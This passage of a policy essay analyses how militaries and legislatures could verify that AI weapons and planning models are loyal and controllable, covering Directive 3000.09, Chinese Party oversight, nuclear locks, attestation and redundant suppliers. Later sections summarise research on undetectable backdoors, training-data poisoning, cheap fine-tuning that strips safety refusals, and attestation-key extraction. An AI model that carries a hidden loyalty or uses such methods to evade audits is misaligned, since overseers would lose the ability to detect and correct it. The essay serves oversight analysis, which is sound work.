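Defenders of internal verification can reply that even an inspector without a veto is a security risk, because the inspector would have to see secret material. Anyone who examines a model's weights closely enough to find a backdoor could also copy them. A list of the inputs that make a targeting model misbehave would be as useful to an enemy as to the engineers repairing the model. The risk raised in the FAI paper, that an evaluator might shape a model, applies to private auditors too. These concerns support having few auditors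 with strict clearances more than they support having none, since the state already shares these secrets with outsiders whenever a company builds the model.

Outside review also takes time. If a supplier replaces its model every month and an outside review takes ten weeks, commanders will have stopped using each model by the time it is certified. An internal team can work within the programme and test each version as it arrives. But the same work would take insiders ten weeks too, so part of the delay comes from thorough testing rather than from using outsiders.

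### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best evidence that a military can organise a serious check on itself is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

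Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

At the earlier review, the officials verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for more instructions. They also look at its protection against tampering, its test plans and a preliminary legal opinion. By the later review, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including an enemy's possible countermeasures,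 and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have clear procedures for turning it off, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could make it fail.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, but the directive requires realistic trials of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. These trials must include a search for unexpected behaviour, and changes to a system require further tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the separate test office, sets standards for the trials, approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was good enough.

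The directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", a person who must act before the weapon can engage. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think tank commentary on the earlier version, noted that the phrase never appeared in department policy. Officials still use it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That establishes who is to blame after an unlawful strike, but it gives no reason to think beforehand that the software is sound.

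As a check against disloyal weapons, this process covers interference by outsiders more clearly than misuse by commanders. The directive's definition of failure includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, so a backdoor that a foreign agent planted at a contractor would count, and testers have to consider whether unauthorised parties could interfere with the weapon. But the directive measures most behaviour against what commanders and operators intended. It defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or things they did not mean to attack, so a drone that fires on a parliament on its commander's orders has not failed in that sense. Only the legal review, which must cover domestic as well as international law, clearly bears on such a case, and the directive does not require a test of how the drone would respond to an illegal command.

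The process also has gaps. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A language model that drafts target options at a headquarters probably belongs to the last group, so the planning software used against Iran may never have needed this approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would bring much of this software under the directive.

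Outsiders have little evidence of how the review works in practice. When the revised directive came out in 2023, Breaking Defense reported an official statement implying that no programme had yet had to undergo the review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. Later that year, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not discuss the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has since sought more information through an enacted provision on the notification of waivers under the directive, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. People outside the department still could not tell a strict review from an idle one, which is a problem for everyone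 except the department's own leaders.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, interprets this order to mean that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

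The change fits the argument from unity of command. A supplier's terms of use let an unelected company limit the armed forces, while under the January policy only the law limits what a commander may do with a model. But the department's own lawyers initially decide what the law allows. The policy therefore removed an external limit, though contract terms had never been a way to verify how a model behaves.

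In its June memorandum, the White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It defines a chain of command as properly designated people who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective.

The last definition matters most for loyalty. Under it, a model that obeyed a general who had just seized the ministry would not be respecting the chain of command, because nobody properly designated him and his objective is unlawful. A perfectly steerable model would obey the general just as it had obeyed the minister, because it pursues whatever objectives its handlers choose. The memorandum combines the two ideas by ordering the adoption of AI that respects the chain of command, but it does not call for a test to distinguish a model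 that obeys only lawful authority from one that obeys whoever controls it.

Its requirements concerning companies and foreign powers are firmer. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no commercial entity or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This partly addresses the concern that a supplier might secretly keep control of a weapon. The rule applies less clearly to a loyalty planted before delivery, because nobody modifies the system afterwards, and a contractual promise does not reveal the loyalty.

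The memorandum also gave the secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review the methods before any publication. The White House also wants a roadmap that includes a test range for national security AI. All of these offices belong to the executive branch, but some are outside the Pentagon, and an intelligence agency might more easily spot a flaw in the army's methods.

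Commentators read the memorandum very differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treats it as one of two directives that show a more cautious and custodial attitude toward advanced AI. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it pays lip service to constitutional rights while speeding up deployment. The text partly supports both readings, because it demands rigorous testing in one paragraph and the removal of barriers to rapid deployment in another.

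### The overdue revision

A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. A search in early December found no revised text, so the public does not know what the revision requires, if it exists. The department could have met the deadline by issuing a version without publishing it, and some of the new rules may be in a classified annex that the memorandum called for within the same 90 days.

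An unpublished version is plausible, because the military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new chapter anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both may be accurate, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the reply describes current practice. But a person who only monitors has less chance to catch a bad decision, so the commander depends more on earlier testing.

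The drafters also have to define what they are regulating. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and recommended updating the existing definitions.

Congress could make some of these choices for the department. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would write the directive's review into law. As Liang describes it, weapons would need ways for people to intervene, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The department would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version is sparser and leaves more to the Pentagon. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in October that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's bill since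 July to protest the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

The Senate's approach would improve internal verification without replacing it. The same officials would conduct the review, but the secretary could no longer weaken it by signing a new directive. War on the Rocks cautions that the administration has disputed Congress's power to limit it and has refused to follow some congressional directions.

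### How separate is a separate test office?

Defenders of the American system can point out that the people who build a weapon don't have the final say on whether it works. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has no programme to protect. The three officials who approve an autonomous weapon have different jobs and different reasons to object. The policy chief may worry about allies and the law, while the vice chairman worries about what happens in combat. The working group that supports them also includes lawyers and testers, although every member must be a government employee or serve in the armed forces.

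This kind of separation needs no outsider, and it could catch many errors and some disloyalty. A captain who tampered with his own unit's drones would have to fool testers who don't work for him, and a contractor would have to fool several offices with no stake in its profits. The department also needs no outsider to guard against an AI model that might slip something into the software it helps write, and it has begun to do so. Rules that took effect in September treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that software teams must record which models they used, and that AI services must let designated authorities audit their use. If a coding model later proved disloyal, investigators could use those records to work out where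 to look.

But the separation exists only as long as the department's leaders want it. According to Liang, the administration's latest budget request would cut the test office's funding by two-thirds. Reorganising the drone programmes may also bring testers and users closer together. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. The project team building it aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. It also says the Senate committee's bill would give a similar new command its own authority to run operational tests.

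The military case for this arrangement is reasonable, because people who will fight with a drone have a strong interest in whether it works and may notice faults that a distant office would miss. They have much less interest in whether it would refuse an unlawful order from their own commander. According to Vincent, the project's leaders also wrote that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

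### The Party and the gun

China's version of internal verification starts from a different principal, the Communist Party. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Party, not to a state separate from it. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and that the gun must never command the Party, and the Party now claims absolute leadership over the armed forces in its constitution. By this standard, an officer who put the law or the nation above the Party would be disloyal. The doctrine also gives the final say to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Xi Jinping has been chairman since 2012. This comes close to requiring loyalty to a single person, though Party theorists would answer that the chairman holds office under the Party's own rules.

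An outside verifier has no place in such a system, because a body that could certify whether the army was loyal, without answering to the Party, would have power over the Party's last means of defending itself. So the Party built its own checks, the best known of which is the political commissar.

Each PLA unit from the regiment upwards has a commander and a commissar of equal standing. The unit's Party committee makes major decisions collectively, and the two officers carry them out together. The commander leads on military matters, while the commissar handles political education, personnel and discipline. The commissar reports through a separate political line up to the Central Military Commission, so the commander does not control the commissar's career. This places the commissar outside the commander's line of authority, though still within the Party. In 2016 Xi further separated oversight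 by having the military's discipline inspectors and its auditors each report directly to the commission.

The commissar system depends on knowing people. A commissar can read an officer's file, watch how he behaves in meetings and ask his colleagues about him, but he has no comparable way to judge a model from its weights. He would have to rely on engineers, and the methods he uses to judge their honesty would not let him check their findings. Chinese regulators have experience testing civilian models for political conformity. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials from the country's internet regulator were putting batches of questions to companies' chatbots and examining the answers. Such a black-box audit can show that a chatbot gives the approved account of Chinese history, but probably not whether it has a hidden loyalty. It is not publicly known whether any Party body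 has examined a military model for hidden loyalties.

Chinese military authors often write that people must stay in command. Commentaries in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, have presented AI as an aid to commanders that cannot replace their judgment. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a review of Chinese-language journal articles for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found defence experts worried that military AI might not be reliable or trustworthy. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

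That affirmation is official policy at the highest level, whereas a newspaper or journal article shows only what its author can safely argue. China has not published a review procedure as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know what reviews a Chinese weapon must pass before it enters service. Foreign analysts rely on inference, and they see pressures both for and against delegating decisions to machines. Party control gives leaders a reason to keep decisions with people whom a committee can supervise. Yet the PLA has openly criticised its own commanders' ability to judge a situation and make decisions, which could make an obedient machine attractive.

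### What the purges show

Recent purges are evidence of how well the Party's checks work. In June 2024 the Party expelled two former defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, for corruption. Li had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's weapons. In October 2025 the Party expelled Miao Hua, who had headed the political work system to which the commissars belong. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general.

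These cases show that the Party can investigate its highest officers, but also that officials in charge of buying weapons and checking others' loyalty reached the top of the system before anyone removed them. The public charges mostly concern corruption and violations of discipline, and do not establish that anyone falsified a weapon's test results.

Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that, according to American intelligence, corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with lids that did not open properly. Other analysts doubted the claim about water, and China has published nothing that would settle it. Analysts also argue that the purges of officers make reports less reliable, because an officer who sees colleagues disappear will hesitate to report bad news to his superiors. This is plausible, but an officer might equally fear that an inspector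 will catch him in a lie, and nobody outside the system can measure which fear is stronger.

### Can a closed system know whether its reports are true?

Critics of internal verification argue that in arrangements like China's, everyone who reports to the leader depends on him for a career, and perhaps for safety, and so tells him what he wants to hear. Anyone he sends to check also depends on him, so the critics conclude that he can never know whether what he hears is true.

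The claim is too strong as stated, because a leader can check some reports against the physical world. If he suspects that his missiles don't work, he can pick one at random and order the crew to fire it that afternoon. To test an AI system that recognises tanks, he can keep a set of photographs that its developers have never seen and count the system's mistakes himself. The people being tested can't flatter him much if they don't know what the test will be. Closed states whose leaders were dangerous to disappoint have built working rockets and nuclear weapons in this way.

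Loyalty is harder to verify than performance because there is no equivalent of a test firing. A disloyal disposition may stay hidden through every surprise inspection, and the leader cannot regularly stage a convincing coup to see which drones would join it. He has to rely on specialists who examine the weights and training data, and he cannot easily judge whether they are right. The claim is therefore much more persuasive about loyalty than about performance. It also applies in part to the United States, where a president who asks whether the arsenal is loyal gets answers from people he can dismiss.

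The best reply is that a ruler can set agencies against each other. Suppose the army, the intelligence service and the Party's discipline inspectors each examine the same model without seeing one another's results. An officer who hides a flaw risks a rival finding it and winning credit for exposing him. The agencies do not have to be honest by nature, as long as each gains from the others' failures.

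How much it helps to have several agencies inspect the same system depends on what the agencies share. Suppose *n* agencies work independently, each has a chance *d* of finding a planted loyalty, and their common superior has a chance *s* of suppressing whatever they find. The chance that an audience outside the hierarchy learns of the loyalty is then (1 − *s*)(1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>). If *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.3, that chance is 35 per cent with one agency and 61 per cent with three. Adding more agencies cannot raise it above 70 per cent, because the superior they all report to still has a 30 per cent chance of suppressing their findings.

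The superior hears the findings before he decides whether to suppress them, so suppression does not keep him uninformed. Rivalry between agencies can therefore give a president or a Party chairman real grounds for confidence, provided that the agencies do not share a blind spot. They would share one if they all relied on the same company's model, or if they all knew which answer he expected. Having two agencies did not help the Soviet leadership much in the early 1980s, when it told both the KGB and military intelligence to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, later said that officers abroad sent in alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

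This rivalry is less useful to a legislature or a public that fears the superior. They could rely on a rival agency only if the superior could neither silence nor dismiss it, and such an agency would be an external verifier.

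## The case that design features can replace outside verification

Some people argue for building control and loyalty into a system so firmly that nobody has to trust its owner or an inspector. They can accept that owners have bad incentives and that a disloyal model may pass its tests. The approach appeals to them because nobody can promote, threaten or dismiss a lock. If a weapon cannot fire without two codes, they argue, the private wishes of the general who commands it matter much less.

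Possible safeguards include authorisation locks, models that refuse unlawful orders, mathematical proofs about software, cryptographic checks on which model is running, and the use of several independent suppliers. Each stops only some of the people who might misuse the AI, and gives little assurance unless someone knows it is in place.

### The nuclear lock

Around 1960, a delegation from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe. On one runway it saw an allied aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry beside it with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the tour, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

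The permissive action link was a better answer. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, defines it as a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter a prescribed code. Designers buried later versions deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass the lock or entering too many wrong codes would leave a thief with a bomb that could not explode.

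Besides the lock, a two-person rule forbids anyone to have access to a nuclear weapon alone, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Modern firing systems also contain two safety switches (stronglinks), each of which operates only when it receives its own pattern of electrical pulses. One of the patterns signals human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. If each switch failed in one accident out of a thousand, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in one accident out of a million, which is the limit the handbook sets for an accidental nuclear explosion.

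These devices protect against thieves, allies and rogue officers, but not against the president, who according to the handbook is the only person with authority to use the weapons. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, nearly every nuclear-armed state gives this authority to the head of state alone. The protection also weakens once the president has authorised a strike. An article in War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards concentrate on the period before presidential authorisation, and argues that unauthorised launch becomes a greater danger after a first limited strike.

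An army could put similar locks on its drones so that a captain without the code could not launch them, which would be a real gain in control. But a bomb makes no choices after its release, whereas an autonomous drone may choose targets for hours after its crew unlocks it, and the lock does not affect whose interests those choices serve. A language model that drafts intelligence briefs has no launch to lock. The two-person rule would also help little at headquarters, because two officers who read the same misleading summary will probably both approve the same strike.

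The rule may be more useful during training. Davidson and colleagues suggest having one team write a model's rules, another turn them into training data, and a third run the training. Someone on one team would then find it much harder to plant a secret loyalty, though two people could still conspire.

### Who checked the locks

Installing the locks took much longer than inventing them. President Kennedy ordered them for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, but when Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1974, the defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had none. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years kept the unlock code in its missile silos at eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force later denied this. If Blair was right, the locks were installed and working but could not stop anyone who knew the code was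 all zeros.

The handbook requires that the people near the weapons also be screened for loyalty and trustworthiness, including through a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that the Pentagon evaluates these people continuously and can disqualify them for reasons such as money problems or security violations. So even the most heavily locked weapons depend on judgements about who is loyal, and nobody yet has an equivalent screening for an AI model.

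In August 2007, airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear cruise missiles onto a bomber at Minot Air Force Base and flew them across the country. Inspectors had regularly examined the procedures that failed. The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the defence secretary, reported in *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008) that crews had stopped formally recording who had custody of a weapon unless it was due to leave the base, and that inspectors had not mentioned this in any of their reports.

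In the inspections that followed, Air Force teams worked alongside more independent inspectors. Between September 2007 and April 2008, the Air Force teams rated 20 of 21 inspections satisfactory. Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which is part of the Pentagon but outside the Air Force, judged five of the units unsatisfactory. The Air Force's ratings stood, but the board called them "somewhat incredible" and found the agency's inspectors more objective.

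All of these inspectors worked for the Pentagon, and the board did not ask for anyone from outside the Pentagon. It wanted the agency to supervise the Air Force's inspectors, and it thought the commander responsible for a nuclear force should be in charge of its inspections. It saw no reason to change the Navy's system, in which both sets of inspectors contribute to a single report. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, a post for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the same task force later recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. Britain also keeps this work in-house. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 538 Regulation of the Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2014) uses "independent" to describe safety regulation within defence.

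The nuclear precedent therefore counts against relying on design alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008) describes more than 140 inspectors spending nearly ten days at one base, decades after engineers had perfected the lock. The precedent is weaker evidence for outside verification, since most of the checking was internal. Its strongest support for outside verification is that a congressional committee noticed the lone sentry.

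### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Unlike a code lock, training an AI to refuse illegal orders could in principle stop a president. If a drone puts the law above its commander's orders, it will refuse to fire on parliament even when the order comes with the correct codes. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars call such systems law-following AI, and contrast them with "AI henchmen" that would break the law for their principals.

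Davidson and colleagues want developers to include a duty to follow the law in the published rules for a model's behaviour. They also want models that help with AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get round security, and they want any model asked to help with a coup to alert independent parties. This last measure needs outsiders, because an alert that goes only to the plotter's own staff is useless.

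A model can refuse an unlawful order only if it has enough information to recognise it as unlawful. A commander who wants to attack protesters can describe them as armed insurgents, and a planning model that sees only his description may find the order lawful. A drone with its own cameras has a better chance of detecting the lie. The law can also be unclear at critical moments, such as when two people claim the presidency after a disputed election and each has a court ruling in their favour. A model has to respond before the dispute is resolved, so its training has in effect already determined whether it sides with one claimant or does nothing. If it does nothing, a small disloyal force may win, as Davidson argued.

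Refusals are also easy to remove. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have worked on the problem since, but a person who has the weights can still retrain them. Davidson and colleagues warn that even a routine update could remove a model's guardrails or add a secret loyalty. They suggest testing models automatically after each update, but note that the training might produce a model that passes the tests despite these flaws.

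A trained refusal therefore restrains a commander who can only give orders, but it does little against one whose engineers can retrain the model overnight. To confirm that the model still refuses, someone has to give the current version unlawful orders and report the results to people who fear the commander. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require such a test, and the commander may prefer to avoid one.

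### What mathematical proof can reach

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input it might receive. A backdoor can escape testing because it is triggered by an input that testers didn't try. The proof covers those inputs too, so it rules out any backdoor that would make the program violate the specification.

Proofs of this kind exist for real software. In 2009, a team in Australia completed one for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, after roughly 20 person-years of work. A Pentagon research programme later ran seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave a team of hackers control of one part of its mission computer. The hackers could not reach the critical systems from there.

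The design view is most persuasive here, because a sceptic does not have to trust the people who wrote the proof. She can check every step herself by running a small program. A proof guards against both careless and malicious programmers, provided that *Q* excludes what the malicious ones want to do. Someone still has to read the specification and confirm that the machine is running the program the proof describes.

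Results for neural networks are much more modest. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, such as that a network would not recommend a turn in a given set of situations. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, whereas a large language model has billions of weights. Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would lack a suitable *Q*, because nobody knows how to write "does not favour the contractor who trained it" as a formula, the way they can write "stays within these coordinates".

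Engineers can still put provable code around an unprovable model. Lin considers AI less risky in nuclear settings if it is separable from the rest of the system and if an independent mechanism can deal with its failures. A small, proven program could sit between a model and a weapon and block any command to fire outside an approved area, after a time limit or after a stop signal. A disloyal model could still pick the wrong target inside the area, but it could not fire outside it. This could give a commander good assurance of some kinds of control, but none of loyalty. The program would not protect against whoever sets the approved area, and it would not catch a model that leaves a line out of an intelligence brief, because no formula describes what is missing.

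### Attestation

Lin also observes that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it is actually running. Cryptographic attestation addresses part of this problem. As a model loads, a chip computes a short fingerprint of its weights and software, signs it with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer, and sends it to whoever is checking. If even one weight has changed, the fingerprint will almost certainly differ from the approved one.

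Attestation protects against people who might swap or alter a model after its approval, such as a supplier, a hacker or a disgruntled captain. The June memorandum forbids suppliers from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge, and attestation would give the government a way to enforce that rule. Together with the access controls and tamper-proof logs that IAPS recommends, attestation would also make it harder for a commander to secretly retrain a law-following model.

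But attestation shows only that the approved weights are running. If the developer planted a loyalty in the model before approval, the model will still pass the check. The same weights can also behave differently if someone changes the standing instructions or documents the model receives, so the fingerprint has to cover those too.

The checker needs the correct fingerprint to compare against and has to trust the chip. In 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a person with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors. An army has physical access to its own servers, so a legislature that wants attestation from the army has to worry about this attack, as does a commander who wants attestation from a distant supplier.

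### Several suppliers

An army could also avoid depending on any single model. Suppose it buys three targeting systems from three companies, and a weapon fires only if at least two of them agree. Each system has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupt is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. The army has cut its risk to about a thirtieth of what it would be with one system. The sum is even a little pessimistic, since two corrupt systems might serve different masters and fail to agree.

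Now suppose there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of a shared fault that corrupts all three. The chance that two or more are corrupt becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0053,

or about 0.53 per cent, nearly 18 times as high. It hardly matters whether the shared fault is additional to each system's 1 per cent or included in it, since the second assumption gives 0.51 per cent. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so better security at each company would barely reduce it unless it also made that fault less likely.

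Requiring all three systems to agree would not help against a shared fault either, and it would let any one corrupt system stop the weapon from firing. If faults are independent, the chance that at least one system is corrupt is about 3 per cent. A failure to fire could be disastrous for a system that defends a base, or for loyal drones that ought to resist a coup.

Shared faults are quite likely in AI. Companies train on much of the same public text. IAPS's example of the researcher who got malicious text into DeepSeek's training data involved public code repositories that any developer might use. Companies may also hire the same contractors to grade answers or train their models on a rival's outputs. Independence is hard to achieve even without such links. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions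 of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Nobody can establish that the systems are independent just by watching them. By the 3/*n* rule, an observer would need to see about 600 sets of three systems without a shared fault to be 95 per cent confident that the risk of one is below 0.5 per cent, and no army has 600 sets of suppliers. The buyer or an auditor therefore has to trace where each company got its data, base models, staff and chips, because rivals will not willingly show each other these records.

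The defence ministry could oversee the three suppliers if it fears a disloyal company. The ministry is a poor choice if the public fears the government, because an executive that can press one supplier for a favourable model can press all three, which makes the ministry a common source of failure.

Davidson and colleagues support buying military AI from several providers so that the systems can monitor one another. They add that the providers need to be similarly capable, because if one is far ahead, its rivals' models may not recognise what its model is doing. They also propose that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Without that rule, a plotter could command every provider's systems.

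### Thompson's regress

Each of these features depends on something else to show that it works, such as a proof checker or a chip. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why this chain of dependence might never end. A compiler is a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions for the machine. Thompson showed that a compiler could add a hidden way into the programs it translates, and pass the trick on to later compilers, without leaving any trace in the code that programmers read. He concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write themselves, however carefully they inspect it. This applies to anyone who uses tools made by someone else, as nearly everyone does.

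Applied to design features, the objection runs as follows:

1. Confidence that a feature is present and working depends on a tool or person that checks it.
2. Someone able to corrupt the feature might also have corrupted the checker.
3. A second checker, brought in to examine the first, raises the same doubt.
4. So design features alone cannot give assurance, and people have to trust someone.

AI developers already face a version of this problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

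The objection shows that good design cannot remove all need for trust. It does not show that the trusted party must be an outsider, since outside inspectors also rely on compilers and chips, or that a corrupt checker is likely. Assurance requires less than a guarantee, and corrupting a lock, a compiler and a chip, each from a different maker, is harder than corrupting the lock alone. How much harder depends on whether the three could share a fault.

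### Backdoors that no audit can find

The problem is worse for trained models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest contractor paid to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can keep a secret key that lets them change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Their example is a bank's loan classifier, but the trainer of a military image classifier might sell an enemy a way to have its tanks classified as buses.

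They prove two main results under different conditions. If the auditor can only query the model, a trainer can put such a backdoor into any classifier, and it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This assumes that the auditor has limited computing power and that standard digital signatures are secure. If the auditor also has the weights and training data, the proof covers only certain simple training methods and assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard. In these cases the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

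The white-box result does not extend to the way companies train large language models, and neither result describes a model that looks for chances to help a hidden principal. But the theorem rules out any general guarantee that a sufficiently skilled audit will find every backdoor. If the owner misses a backdoor, an independent inspector with the same access and computing power will miss it too.

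*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a recent preprint, argues that a defender can reconstruct backdoors that an attacker plants only by labelling poisoned training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn any rule the model can, and the attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the model to learn. Kaneko tested two rules based on secret keys, one simple and one hard, on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with the simple key and both stayed at the level of chance with the hard one.

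This gives an auditor limited reassurance, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a person who doesn't know that a backdoor exists is unlikely to have. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor is present. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proof. A developer's chief executive could arrange either kind of tampering more easily than could an outsider who slips text into a public repository.

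### Wheeler's reply

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler answered Thompson in 2005 and expanded on his answer in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. A programmer who distrusts a compiler but has its readable code can translate that code with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to translate the same code again. If the final result matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect does what its readable code says, unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching trick. The unrelated compiler can be slow or full of other faults. The programmer can therefore do without a fully trusted inspector if she has two toolmakers who are unlikely to share the same corruption.

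The method works well for the conventional software in locks, proof checkers and attestation systems, but poorly for trained models. A model's closest equivalent to readable code is its training data, training program and random numbers. If a second team repeated the training and got identical weights, that would show the weights came from those inputs, but if the data contained a poisoned example, both runs would produce the same disloyal model.

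Identical weights are also hard to get. Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips, and small differences in the order of calculations change the result, so two untampered runs usually produce different models. The runs are easier to match if both teams use the same hardware and software, but then they lose the independence that makes Wheeler's comparison convincing. Repeating a frontier training run could also cost many millions of dollars, whereas anyone can recompile a compiler cheaply. Comparing the two models' answers instead can't reliably reveal tampering, because untampered models often disagree and the comparison is unlikely to include the secret trigger.

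The strongest remaining version of Wheeler's idea is one of the remedies that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss. A trainer could use cryptography to prove that they had followed a standard training procedure correctly. Several servers would jointly generate the random numbers, which would be truly random as long as at least one server was honest. The proof would require much more computation than the training itself. The method would suit a customer who only rents computing power, but armies mostly buy a developer's expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues consider that case considerably harder and leave it to future work.

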